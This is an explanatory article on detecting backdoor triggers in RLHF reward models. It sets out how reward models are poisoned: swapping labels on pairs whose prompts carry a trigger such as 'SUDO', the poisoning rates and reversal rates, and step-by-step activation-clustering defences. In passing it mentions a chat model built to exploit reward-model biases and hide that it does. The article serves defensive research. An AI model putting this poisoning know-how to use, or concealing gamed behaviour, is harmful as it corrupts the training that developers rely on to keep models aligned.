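# Detecting backdoor triggers in text reward models

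## Reward models, backdoors and what a detector has to work with

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score for how good the response is. Developers train reward models on human judgments and then use the scores to train chat models, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A backdoored reward model scores good responses above bad ones unless the text contains the trigger, in which case it scores the bad ones higher. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so a backdoored reward model passes them.

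Research on backdoors began with image classifiers in 2017, and the first defences followed in 2018. The field still works mostly with images. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two datasets of very small images. Most of the tools for checking a reward model therefore come from work on image classifiers, and anyone using them has to know how the two kinds of system differ.

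### How a reward model works

A reward model starts life as an ordinary language model. Such a model ends in a component that turns its internal state into a probability for every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Developers remove that component and attach a linear head: a list of weights w, one for each number in the internal state, plus at most a constant b. In the default design that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the head reads the internal state h at the last token of the response:

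r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. The last token is the natural place to read the score because a language model works from left to right and has processed the whole conversation only at that point. Other designs include outcome reward models, which score every token, process reward models, which score every step of a chain of reasoning, and chat models prompted to act as judges. Most preference training still uses a single score for each response.

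The training data consists of preference pairs, each a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability:

P(chosen preferred) = sigmoid(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the model gives the chosen response a score of 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82 that the chosen response is preferred. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, which here is 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, because only the gap matters, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. A single score therefore tells us little by itself, which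 makes it harder to spot a backdoor by looking for odd scores.

The gap also determines how much influence each pair has on the model's weights during training. This influence is proportional to 1 − sigmoid(gap), which is 0.18 for a pair that the model already ranks correctly by 1.5 and 0.82 for a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same margin. A poisoned pair, one altered to plant a backdoor, typically has the trigger in its prompt and its two labels swapped. Early in training the model ranks such a pair against its label, so at a margin of 1.5 the pair has more than four times the influence of a clean pair that the model ranks correctly by the same margin. The model can use the trigger to fit both kinds of pair at once. This is probably part of why a small share of poisoned pairs can be enough to plant a backdoor.

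After training, the reward model replaces the human judges. The chat model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. If the reward model has a hidden reversal, this process rewards bad responses whenever a prompt contains the trigger. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several candidate responses, and there a reversal takes effect without further training.

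A corrupted reward model does not always corrupt the chat model trained with it. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) trained reward models to reverse their preferences when the trigger word "SUDO" was present. The chat model picked up the harmful behaviour only when they had poisoned about 5% of the preference pairs, far more than it took to corrupt the reward model. This offers only limited protection, because 3% was enough when they ran the reinforcement learning for two passes instead of one.

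### What a backdoor means for a model with one output

Rando and Tramèr define the reversal formally. Write t for the trigger and x + t for the prompt with the trigger in it, and take a preference pair whose chosen response really is the better one. A backdoored reward model satisfies both of these:

r(x, y_chosen) > r(x, y_rejected)

r(x + t, y_chosen) < r(x + t, y_rejected)

No real model reverses its ranking on every pair, so the practical measure is the reversal rate, the share of correctly ranked pairs whose ranking flips when the tester adds the trigger. Plain accuracy is easier to misread. A reward model that ranks 74% of clean pairs correctly and reverses every ranking under the trigger will score 26%, not zero, because it now ranks correctly the pairs it used to get wrong. A trigger that only made the rankings random would push both accuracy and the reversal rate towards 50%.

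The definition must also require that people still prefer the same response after the change, a condition that *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) makes explicit. If someone adds "answer in one sentence" to a prompt, a short response may rightly overtake a long one, and that would not be a backdoor. Flips that meet this condition also occur in reward models that nobody has tampered with. The same paper produced them by rewording responses without changing their meaning. A backdoor differs from these flips because someone put it there during training and because one trigger flips rankings across many unrelated prompts.

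Researchers developed the standard detectors for image classifiers rather than reward models. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained networks to read handwritten digits and planted a trigger of a few bright pixels in one corner of the image. In their single-target attack, the trigger makes the network misread one chosen digit as another, such as a 1 as a 5. On clean images, the backdoored networks' error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, so a test on clean data would have missed the attack. The poisoned images in such an attack all carry the same wrong label, so a detector can search that class for images that don't belong.

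A reversal has no target class. Gu and colleagues also built an all-to-all attack, in which the trigger makes the network label each digit as the next one up. This is the closest image counterpart to a reversal because the triggered output depends on what the clean output would have been. The network gave the attacker's intended label to more than 99% of triggered images. An ordinary network can therefore learn to compute the answer and then change it, even though this rule is more complicated than answering 5 whenever the trigger appears.

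In a reward model with a linear head, the trigger sits in the prompt, which both responses share. If it only added a fixed vector v to the internal state, both scores would change by w · v, where w is the head's weight vector, and the ranking would stay the same. To reverse the ranking, the trigger must interact with the content of the responses so that the good one's score falls relative to the bad one's. A detector may well find a large shift common to both responses that marks the trigger's presence but has nothing to do with the reversal.

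*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) tested a reward-model backdoor with the trigger in a different place, inside one of the two responses, where it makes that response win. Adding a fixed bonus to the response's score is enough to do this, and the design is much closer to a single-target attack on an image classifier. A detector that works on one of these backdoor designs may not work on the other.

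### Activations, layers and token positions

Many detectors examine a network's internal values instead of only its scores. A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, multiplies them by its weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations vary with the input, so the activations record how the network processed each input.

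In a language model, every layer produces a list of activations for every token. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token in each layer produces about 39 million numbers when it reads a 300-token conversation. A detector has to choose which of them to use.

The model works from left to right, so a trigger can only affect activations at its own position and later ones. For a trigger at the end of the prompt, the useful positions are therefore the trigger itself and everything after it. The standard recipe applies the training loss only at the last token and discards the outputs at all other positions, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes. Any effect a backdoor has on the score must therefore show up in the last layer's activations at that token, but it may be hard to see because those activations also encode everything else that affects the score. The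 alternative is to average activations over all the response tokens, as *Preference Instability in Reward Models* does at layer 12. This uses more of the text but can dilute a signal that is present in only a few tokens.

The choice of layer also matters, and no rule determines it in advance. In their digit networks, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that responded to the trigger. They found no such filters in their street-sign classifier, but three groups of units in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was in the picture. These image results are a reason to look at activations, but they don't guarantee that a text model will have units that respond so clearly to a trigger.

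### Three detection tasks

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean finding the poisoned examples in a training set, flagging triggered inputs while the model is in use, or deciding whether a given model has a backdoor and what its trigger is. The detector has different material to work with in each task, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

Finding poisoned examples suits an organisation that has bought or collected preference data and fears that an annotator has tampered with it, since the organisation can train a model on the data. Two methods for this are activation clustering and spectral signatures. Activation clustering splits the activations of each class into two groups and checks whether one is poisoned. Spectral signatures are the traces that poisoned examples leave in the main direction of variation of the activations. If the organisation finds the bad pairs,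 it can delete them and train again.

Methods for flagging triggered inputs examine one input at a time. Some look only at the text. ONION deletes words one by one and checks whether the rest becomes more predictable to a language model, as *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains. This catches a rare word inserted into a normal sentence but can miss a trigger based on sentence structure or input length. *SpecGuard* (2026) compares the suspect model's behaviour with that of a clean model as text is generated, rather than searching for a particular form of trigger. A reward model generates no text, so a user would have to compare scores or activations instead. Reward models also score responses one at a time, so a detector that relies on the difference between two responses needs both of them. Developers usually know the prompts for reinforcement learning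 beforehand, so they can screen them without time pressure.

An auditor who has downloaded a reward model from a public repository has to judge the whole model. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue that such an auditor should expect to have the weights and an idea of the behaviour to worry about, but no training data and no clean model for comparison. Attackers may have deleted the poisoned data, and with an open model the auditor never had it. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which deals with language models that act as classifiers, similarly assumes access to the trained model and a small set of clean examples. Some whole-model methods only report that a model looks abnormal, while others search for the trigger itself. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) credits Neural Cleanse as the first defence to search for the trigger. Neural Cleanse constructs a candidate trigger for every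 class and looks for a class whose candidate stands out. A reward model has no classes to run through, but the auditor can look for an addition to the prompt that reverses rankings.

| Task | Training data | Weights | Clean examples | Reference model | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find poisoned training examples | Required | Required, from a model trained on the data | Useful for setting thresholds | Not required | Activation clustering, spectral signatures |
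| Flag triggered inputs in use | Not required | Required if the method reads activations | Usually required | Required by some methods | Word filters, activation detectors, comparison with a clean model |
| Judge a model and find its trigger | Not required | Usually required | A small set | Required by some methods, often unavailable | Anomaly tests on the model, trigger search |

Someone who can only send text to a reward model and read its scores has even fewer options, mainly filtering text and trying out candidate triggers.

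Clean examples are harder to obtain for a reward model than the table suggests. Abad and colleagues call a trusted clean set a standard assumption, and it is easy to meet for images because most people agree on what a stop sign looks like. For a reward model, a clean example is a preference pair with a trustworthy label, and annotators often disagree. Rando and Tramèr's unpoisoned 7-billion-parameter reward model ranked only 73% of its test pairs correctly. Since the reversal rate counts only correctly ranked pairs, an auditor with 200 clean pairs and a similar model would have about 146 usable pairs, enough to estimate a reversal rate near 50% to within about eight percentage points either way.

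## Published reward models with known backdoors

When a detector finds nothing in a reward model, the model may be clean or the detector may have missed a backdoor. To find out which is more likely, a tester has to try the detector on reward models with known triggers. Very few of these are public, and nearly all come from Rando, Tramèr and the SPY Lab, a research group at ETH Zurich.

### The SUDO models

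Rando and Tramèr built their reward models in 2023 on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Meta's family of language models. They trained the reward models to rank responses using Anthropic's public "helpful and harmless" (HH) dataset, but only the part in which annotators had picked the less harmful of two responses. The same annotator wrote each prompt and ranked the responses to it, so a single dishonest annotator could have planted both a trigger and a wrong label.

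To imitate such an annotator, Rando and Tramèr chose pairs at random, added SUDO to the end of each prompt and swapped the two labels. They trained a separate model for each of six poisoning rates, from 0.5% (212 pairs) to 10% (4,253 pairs). One passage of their paper mistakenly gives the lowest rate as 0.05%. The appendix has the correct figure, since 212 pairs make up 0.5% of the data if 4,253 make up 10%.

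Before attaching the linear head, they fine-tuned each Llama model on prompts and chosen responses from both the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of HH, including the poisoned pairs. They did not remove the poisoned pairs at this stage, for simplicity, and report that the attack also works without them there. Their inclusion matters for testing detectors on these models, because the trigger was present in two rounds of training and the network's activations may carry traces of both.

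They then measured accuracy on about 2,200 test pairs, once without the trigger and once with SUDO added to every prompt. All figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

| Poisoning rate | 7B, clean | 7B, with SUDO | 13B, clean | 13B, with SUDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
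| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

Clean accuracy does not reveal the backdoor at any of these poisoning rates, and every poisoned 7B model scored slightly higher than the unpoisoned one. With the trigger present, 212 poisoned pairs were enough to push accuracy well below the 50% expected from random ranking. Raising the poisoning rate above 5% had little further effect because accuracy was already close to the 26% that a complete reversal would give. The 13B model was no more resistant to the attack than the 7B model. Each row reports only one trained model of each size, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. For example, the 13B model was slightly more accurate under the trigger at 4% poisoning than at 3%.

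Rando and Tramèr also tried poisoning only the most harmful conversations, or only conversations about murder, instead of choosing pairs at random. They judged both methods about as effective as random poisoning. In the 7B model, the murder-only version was weaker at 0.5%, where accuracy under the trigger was 54.4%, and stronger at 3%, where it was 30.2%. The test pairs were the same general set as before, so a trigger the model had seen only in conversations about murder reversed its rankings on other subjects too. An auditor who finds poisoned pairs on one topic shouldn't assume that the damage is limited to that topic.

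Rando and Tramèr also trained 7B models with six other triggers: a single dollar sign, the made-up word "chuela2502", a jumble of digits and punctuation, "BeHarmfulNow", a row of five question marks, and a long compound word. Accuracy followed much the same course whichever trigger they used, though they show this only in a chart, without exact values. The question marks are the hardest for a filter that looks for strange words to catch, because people often type them.

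### Measuring the strength of a backdoor

SPY Lab has published the 7B model with 10% poisoning on Hugging Face. Its description includes the trigger and the poisoning rate. Users must accept conditions before downloading the weights, which are about 26 gigabytes at the published precision. They also have to run the model on their own hardware.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* measured this model's reversal rate in 2026. For each preference pair, the tester scores both responses without the trigger and drops the pair if the model ranks them wrongly. The tester then inserts the trigger just before the marker that opens the assistant's final turn, leaves both responses unchanged, and scores them again. The pair counts as reversed if the better response no longer has the higher score.

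Without the trigger, the model ranked about 1,709 of 2,312 HH test pairs correctly (73.9%). Adding the trigger, SUDO, reversed 1,580 of those correct rankings (92.5%). On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, it reversed 665 of about 686 correct rankings (96.9%). The sampling error is about ±1.3 percentage points for both reversal rates.

The TruthfulQA figure is the more informative of the two. Each TruthfulQA pair contains a good answer and a poor one written by a language model, and most pairs have nothing to do with harm. The poisoned training pairs were all about harmlessness, yet the trigger reversed the model's preference for truthful answers at least as reliably. An auditor can therefore look for a similar backdoor using clean pairs from a different source, which helps when the original training data is missing.

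Accuracy alone doesn't determine the reversal rate, the share of correctly ranked pairs that the trigger flips. In the 7B model with 0.5% poisoning, the trigger lowered accuracy from 74.5% to 42.5%. The reversal rate was 43% if the trigger left every wrongly ranked pair wrong, 77% if it corrected all of them, and about 65% if it flipped right and wrong pairs at the same rate. Rando and Tramèr published only the accuracies, so the reversal rates of their weaker backdoors are uncertain by more than 30 percentage points.

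The reversal rate has a blind spot of its own, because it counts a narrow flip and a wide one alike. The reward margin, the gap between the two scores, fills it in:

m = r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)

m_t = r(x + t, y_chosen) − r(x + t, y_rejected)

The shift is m − m_t. If a model scores the two responses 2.0 and 0.5 without the trigger, the margin is 1.5. If it scores them 0.7 and 1.9 with the trigger, the margin is −1.2 and the shift is 2.7.

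Rando and Tramèr plotted each test pair's margin with SUDO against its margin without it. In the unpoisoned models, pairs with a large margin kept a large margin when SUDO was present. In the poisoned models the relation was negative, so pairs with a large margin without SUDO tended to have a large margin in the wrong direction with it. This relation grew stronger as the poisoning rate rose.

The negative correlation between m and m_t means that the trigger's effect depends on the model's preference without it, roughly as if the trigger multiplied the margin by a negative number. If the trigger only subtracted a fixed amount from every margin, close pairs would flip and clear-cut pairs would not, but m_t would still rise with m. The correlation is therefore worth reporting alongside the reversal rate. Rando and Tramèr rescaled both margins before plotting them, so their charts show the direction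 of the effect but not its size in units of reward.

Both measures need two controls, one with an ordinary word in place of the trigger and one with the trigger in a reward model that has no backdoor. The unpoisoned 7B model's accuracy barely changed when Rando and Tramèr added SUDO, which suggests that the word has little effect by itself, although flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right could have cancelled out.

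A high reversal rate does not prove that someone planted a backdoor. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* also tested Beaver-7B, a safety-trained reward model with no planted trigger. Attaching a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one flipped 76.0% of its correctly ranked HH pairs. This test allowed more attempts than the SUDO test, trying up to five combinations of phrases on each pair and stopping at the first that worked. The added phrases were also judgments about the responses, whereas SUDO is in the prompt and is the same for both. That difference in the added text is better evidence of a backdoor than the reversal rate.

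### Earlier reward-model backdoors

Two other experiments from 2023 often appear alongside the SUDO models, but they measured something different. The first, *BadGPT* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023), used DistilBERT, a small text model, as its reward model and IMDB film reviews as a stand-in for human preferences. The trigger was "cf" and the poisoning rate was 10%. The backdoored reward model classified 92.47% of clean inputs correctly, compared with 92.72% without the attack, and produced the attacker's intended output on 97.23% of triggered inputs. When it was used to train GPT-2, an early language model, the backdoor carried over and succeeded 98.37% of the time.

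This reward model is in effect a sentiment classifier for reviews, so a detector designed for classifiers can work on it almost unchanged. Success would therefore be weak evidence that the detector works on a model trained on preference pairs. DistilBERT also attends to text in both directions, so a trigger can alter activations at earlier positions as well as later ones, whereas in Llama it cannot affect earlier positions.

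*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* is closer to the real setting, because its models were trained on ranked responses. Shen and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data for two reward models, one built on a version of GPT-2 with about 0.1 billion parameters and the other on the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They did this on four datasets, covering technical questions, translation, summaries and paraphrases of tweets. They put either "GOOD!" or "THAT IS A GOOD QUESTION!" in front of a response as the trigger, then labelled that response as preferred.

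The one-word trigger succeeded in 82.0% to 88.6% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, and the sentence trigger in 86.9% to 91.0%. Averaged over the four datasets, the LLaMA model's success rates were 85.5% for the word and 88.4% for the sentence. Clean accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.0 points in fifteen of the sixteen combinations. It rose by 5.2 points in the other, which seems more likely to be a misprint than a real effect of poisoning.

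These success rates overstate the backdoor's effect because they count every pair in which the response with the trigger wins, including pairs that the model would have ranked wrongly anyway. For LLaMA on technical questions, the success rate was 84.3%, but the unpoisoned model ranked 67.0% of those pairs correctly, so the worse response already won about a third of the time without a trigger. Some of the rise above a third may come from the trigger's wording, since an untampered reward model might also favour a response that opens with praise. Shen and colleagues report no success rate for the triggers on unpoisoned models, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from that of the backdoor.

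### The limits of the test bed

SPY Lab's *competition reward trojan1*, *competition reward trojan2* and *competition reward trojan5* are also available. Each of these poisoned reward models was used to help train a chat model for a 2024 competition in finding triggers. Their descriptions include neither the trigger nor the poisoning rate, so a tester has to obtain the trigger elsewhere before treating them as known cases. The reward model that SPY Lab used to score competition entries is also public. It is a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, so it is a natural candidate for a reference model. But separately trained models differ in many ways besides the backdoor, so a detector that finds a difference between them hasn't necessarily found the trigger.

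The SUDO model is also outdated. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports that it scores 41.8% on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models that includes mathematics and factual accuracy, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a recent model of similar size, scores 87.0%. The SUDO model learned its preferences from one dataset with a single criterion, harmlessness, so studying it cannot show whether a backdoor would look the same inside a reward model that has learned many more distinctions.

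A bigger worry is that this test bed is too easy. The released model was trained on thousands of poisoned pairs, all with the same trigger word in the same place, and the trigger reverses its preferences almost completely. Rando and Tramèr thought that poisoning 5% of the data might be impractical for a real attacker. An attack with 212 poisoned pairs, the number used for their weakest models, is more realistic and would leave a detector far fewer examples to find. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tested a detector based on sparse autoencoders on the 10% model, so that recent result also comes from an easy case.

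Newer public reward models with a documented trigger are hard to find because later research has mostly focused on other questions. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes poisoning a reward model without a trigger word, by swapping the labels on pairs about a chosen topic. The reversal rate doesn't directly apply to such a model because there is no trigger to add to a prompt. The tester would have to compare its accuracy on that topic with a clean model's accuracy on the same pairs.

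Other work bypasses the reward model or measures only the chat model's output. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the preference pairs in direct preference optimization, which trains a chat model on the pairs without a separate reward model. *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* used questions beginning with "How" as the trigger and longer answers as the goal. The poisoned chat model wrote longer answers than the clean one for 70.15% of prompts with the trigger and 54.37% of those without it. *PoisonBench* (2024) tests language models trained on poisoned preferences, and *GREAT* (2025) uses emotional tone as a trigger. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model for testing audits, but it is a chat model that exploits reward models' biases and hides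 that it does so.

Anyone who wants to test a detector on reward models with weak backdoors will probably have to train those models themselves. They can use Rando and Tramèr's public code, then compare their models' accuracies with the published ones to check that the copies behave like the originals.

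## Activation clustering, step by step

Activation clustering finds poisoned examples in a training set. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) presented it as the first method to do so without any trusted data. One earlier defence for handwritten digits needed at least 10,000 images known to be clean. Chen and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers and one small text classifier, but not on a reward model.

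A backdoored classifier can give two inputs the same label for different reasons, and activation clustering relies on this. Suppose a network has learned to classify a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. It uses the features of speed limit signs to classify a real one, but the features of stop signs plus the sticker to classify the altered stop sign. The activations just before the output should therefore differ, even though the output is the same.

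Chen and colleagues also suggest why training doesn't erase this difference. To tell clean stop signs from speed limit signs, the network must represent them differently, and a poisoned stop sign still looks mostly like a stop sign. Training doesn't require the network to separate one speed limit sign from another in this way. When the researchers plotted the activations for one poisoned class of digits, the poisoned images lay close to clean images of the digits they came from.

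### The procedure

1. Train the classifier on the suspect data, including any poisoned examples.
2. Run every training example through the trained network and record the activations of the last hidden layer, the one before the output.
3. Sort the examples by label and treat each class separately.
4. Reduce each example's activations to about ten numbers.
5. Split each class into two clusters with k-means.
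6. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The first step deliberately trains a backdoored model because the difference in activations exists only if the network has learned the backdoor. In the second step, Chen and colleagues used the last hidden layer because adding earlier layers made detection worse on images of digits. Early layers mostly respond to simple features such as edges, which do little to explain the network's output.

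The fourth step is necessary because, as the number of dimensions grows, a point's nearest and farthest neighbors end up at similar distances, which makes distance less informative. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis (ICA), a method for finding directions along which the data vary independently. It worked better than the more common principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation. Reducing the data to six, ten or fourteen dimensions gave roughly equal results.

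K-means starts with two provisional centres. It assigns every point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to minimise the total squared distance from the points to their centres. A bad choice of starting centres can lead to a poor split, so users normally run it several times. Chen and colleagues tried three other clustering algorithms and found k-means the best for speed and accuracy.

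### Why a clean class also splits in two

K-means with k=2 returns two clusters whether or not a class contains poison, but the cluster sizes are a clue to whether it does. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) explain in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* that a class that forms a single group tends to split into halves. For example, splitting ten points at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 into five and five gives a total squared distance of 20 from the cluster means, while splitting them into two and eight gives 42.5, so k-means chooses the even split. A poisoned class should instead split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one.

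Guo and colleagues warn that k-means works poorly when clusters differ greatly in size, so it can miss a small poisoned group. A rough calculation shows why. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, d the distance between the centres of the poisoned and clean groups, and σ the standard deviation of the clean group in its widest direction. Separating the two groups lowers the average squared distance to the cluster centres by ε(1 − ε)d², while cutting a bell-shaped clean group through the middle lowers it by about 0.64σ². Separating the groups therefore gives the larger reduction when d is more than about 2.7σ at 10% poisoning, or about 8σ at 1%. ICA usually rescales its directions to equal variance, which gives a small, distant group more weight. That may be part of why it worked better than PCA.

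### Deciding whether a cluster is poisoned

The rule that takes the least compute uses relative cluster size. The user sets a limit on the share of a class that an attacker could plausibly have poisoned, and flags the smaller cluster if its share is below that limit. It needs no further training, but it fails if the attacker poisons more than the limit or if a clean class splits unevenly.

A second rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each point, a is the average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The documentation for scikit-learn's *silhouette_score*, a widely used implementation, gives the formula:

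s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score for the whole clustering is the average of s over all points. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values mean better-separated clusters.

Suppose each example has only one number after reduction, with 1, 2 and 3 in one cluster and 9 and 10 in the other. For the point at 3, a is 1.5 and b is 6.5, so s is 5 / 6.5, or 0.77. The average over all five points is 0.84. Six evenly spaced points cut in half score 0.51, even though there is no real gap between the halves. In ten dimensions the scores are much lower because distances are more alike. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but using it with a different number of dimensions without checking it on clean data would be a mistake.

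Their third rule is exclusionary reclassification. The user removes a suspect cluster, trains a new model on the remaining data, and has it classify the removed examples. The new model should give most clean examples their original label, but because it has never learned the trigger, it should give most poisoned examples the label of the class they came from. If l removed examples get their original label and p get the most common other label, the score is l / p. Chen and colleagues treat a cluster as poisoned if its score is below 1. For example, if the new model classifies 100 removed "speed limit" images as 4 speed limits, 90 stop signs and 6 others, the score is 4 / 90, or about 0.04.

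This rule works only if the poisoned examples are mislabeled. Guo and colleagues distinguish attacks that change labels from clean-label attacks, which add the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class. A retrained model would assign those examples the label they already have, so their cluster would look clean. Rando and Tramèr's attack changes labels by swapping the two labels of a preference pair.

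Software packages differ on this step, and their settings can change the result. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.detector.poison* module, the "smaller" rule treats the smaller cluster of every class as poisoned. On clean data it would flag almost half of some classes, so the flagged examples are only candidates for further checks. The default in trojanvision's *training_filtering* module is stricter. It flags a cluster only if the silhouette score is above 0.1 and the cluster holds less than 35% of the class.

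### The original experiments

For the MNIST digits, Chen and colleagues used a trigger of inverted pixels in one corner and labelled each poisoned image as the next digit up, an all-to-all design introduced by Gu and colleagues. With 10% poisoning, clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of images into poisoned and clean. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are poisoned with the share of poisoned images that are flagged, was 99.96%. Results at 15% and 33% were nearly identical. Clustering the raw pixels at 10% gave an F1 score of only 15.8%, so the useful signal came from the network's activations rather than the visible mark in the images.

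The second image dataset was LISA, a collection of American traffic signs cut from video. The trigger was a picture of a sticky note added to stop signs, which were then labelled as speed limit signs. Detection was perfect at 15% and 33% poisoning. Chen and colleagues could not plant a working backdoor in this classifier with 10% or less of the target class poisoned, so the experiment does not show how well detection works at those rates.

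They also checked whether k-means would split a varied class along its natural divisions instead of separating out the poison. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, "7+", and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. Accuracy was still 99.9%. The network had not been trained to distinguish a 7 from an 8 in the merged class, so those differences were small in its last hidden layer. Accuracy was 100% for a class of assorted warning signs poisoned with both stop signs and speed limit signs.

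These scores measure how well the two clusters match the true split between poisoned and clean examples. A user who doesn't know that split has to rely on the decision rules to tell which clusters to distrust. Chen and colleagues tested the rules on poisoned and clean versions of ten classes, nine from the image experiments and one, the negative class, from the text experiment.

| Class | Smaller cluster, poisoned / clean | Silhouette, poisoned / clean | Retraining score, poisoned / clean |
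|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% / 47% | 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 15.18 |
| Digit 1 | 15% / 42% | 0.33 / 0.11 | 0 / 8.92 |
| Digit 2 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 8.35 |
| Digit 3 | 15% / 44% | 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 6.49 |
| Digit 4 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0 / 15.47 |
| Digit 5 | 15% / 37% | 0.16 / 0.08 | 0 / 9.40 |
| Digits 7+ | 15% / 30% | 0.15 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 23.74 |
| Speed limit signs | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 3.54 |
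| Warning signs | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 5.83 |
| Negative film reviews | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 315.5 |

Retraining is the only rule that gets all ten classes right at its suggested threshold, and Chen and colleagues recommend it. Some of its scores don't match the percentages printed beside them. For the poisoned film reviews, 5% got their own label and 95% got the other one, which gives a score of 0.05, but the printed score is 0.01. None of these discrepancies moves a class across the threshold of 1.

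The silhouette score is the weakest of the three. A threshold of 0.15 misses digit 2, the speed limit signs and the warning signs. A threshold of 0.10 still misses the warning signs and wrongly flags three clean classes. The warning signs had the same score as the clean class even though k-means had separated their poisoned images perfectly.

Relative cluster size identifies poisoning here only with a well-chosen limit. The largest poisoned cluster held 29% of its class, and the smallest cluster in a clean class held 30%. A limit of 35% would have flagged every poisoned cluster but also two clean classes.

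### The text experiment

Chen and colleagues used film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes for their text experiment, which they call an initial exploration. Their classifier, a small convolutional network, labelled each review positive or negative. This kind of network slides filters over a few words at a time and keeps each filter's strongest response, so it can recognise an unusual word wherever it appears.

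The trigger was the made-up signature "travelerthehorse". Chen and colleagues copied 10% of the positive reviews, put the signature at the end of each copy, labelled the copies negative and added them to the training set. The trained network classified positive reviews as negative when they ended with the signature, but Chen and colleagues don't give a success rate.

K-means split the negative class into clusters of 4,798 and 479 reviews. The smaller cluster, 9.1% of the class, contained all the poisoned reviews and no others. If the two classes started out the same size, the poisoned reviews made up just under 5% of the training set. When Chen and colleagues removed the smaller cluster and retrained, the new model classified 95% of the removed reviews as positive.

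They also looked for the main topics in each cluster, which a person can do without knowing the trigger. Typical words included "bad" and "dull" in the large cluster, and "good", "fun" and the signature in the small one. One review in the small cluster was "Best indie of the year, so far", followed by the signature and labeled negative. Reading a text dataset this way takes little effort and can reveal the trigger as well as the poisoned examples.

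This was the first evidence that activation clustering could work on language, but the test was easy. The trigger was a word that never occurs in ordinary reviews, it was always in the same place, and Chen and colleagues report only one poisoning rate. The network also had only two classes to separate, and the poisoned reviews came from the class opposite to the label they were given. The result gives little evidence about whether the method works when the trigger is a common word or a row of question marks, or when the model is a large language model that represents far more than whether a review is favourable.

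### A version from 2026

Eight years later, the procedure has changed little. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) combines it with a spectral score, which measures how far an example lies along its class's main direction of variation. The clustering part reduces activations to ten dimensions with PCA, runs k-means with k=2, and flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the class. An example's fused score is the average of its cluster's flag (0 or 1) and its spectral rank within its class.

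Tamang tested image classifiers on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays with two classes, and on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The trigger was a white square, and every poisoned image got the label of one target class. The results below are averages over five training runs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The target-class shares at 1% and 5% follow from the class sizes.

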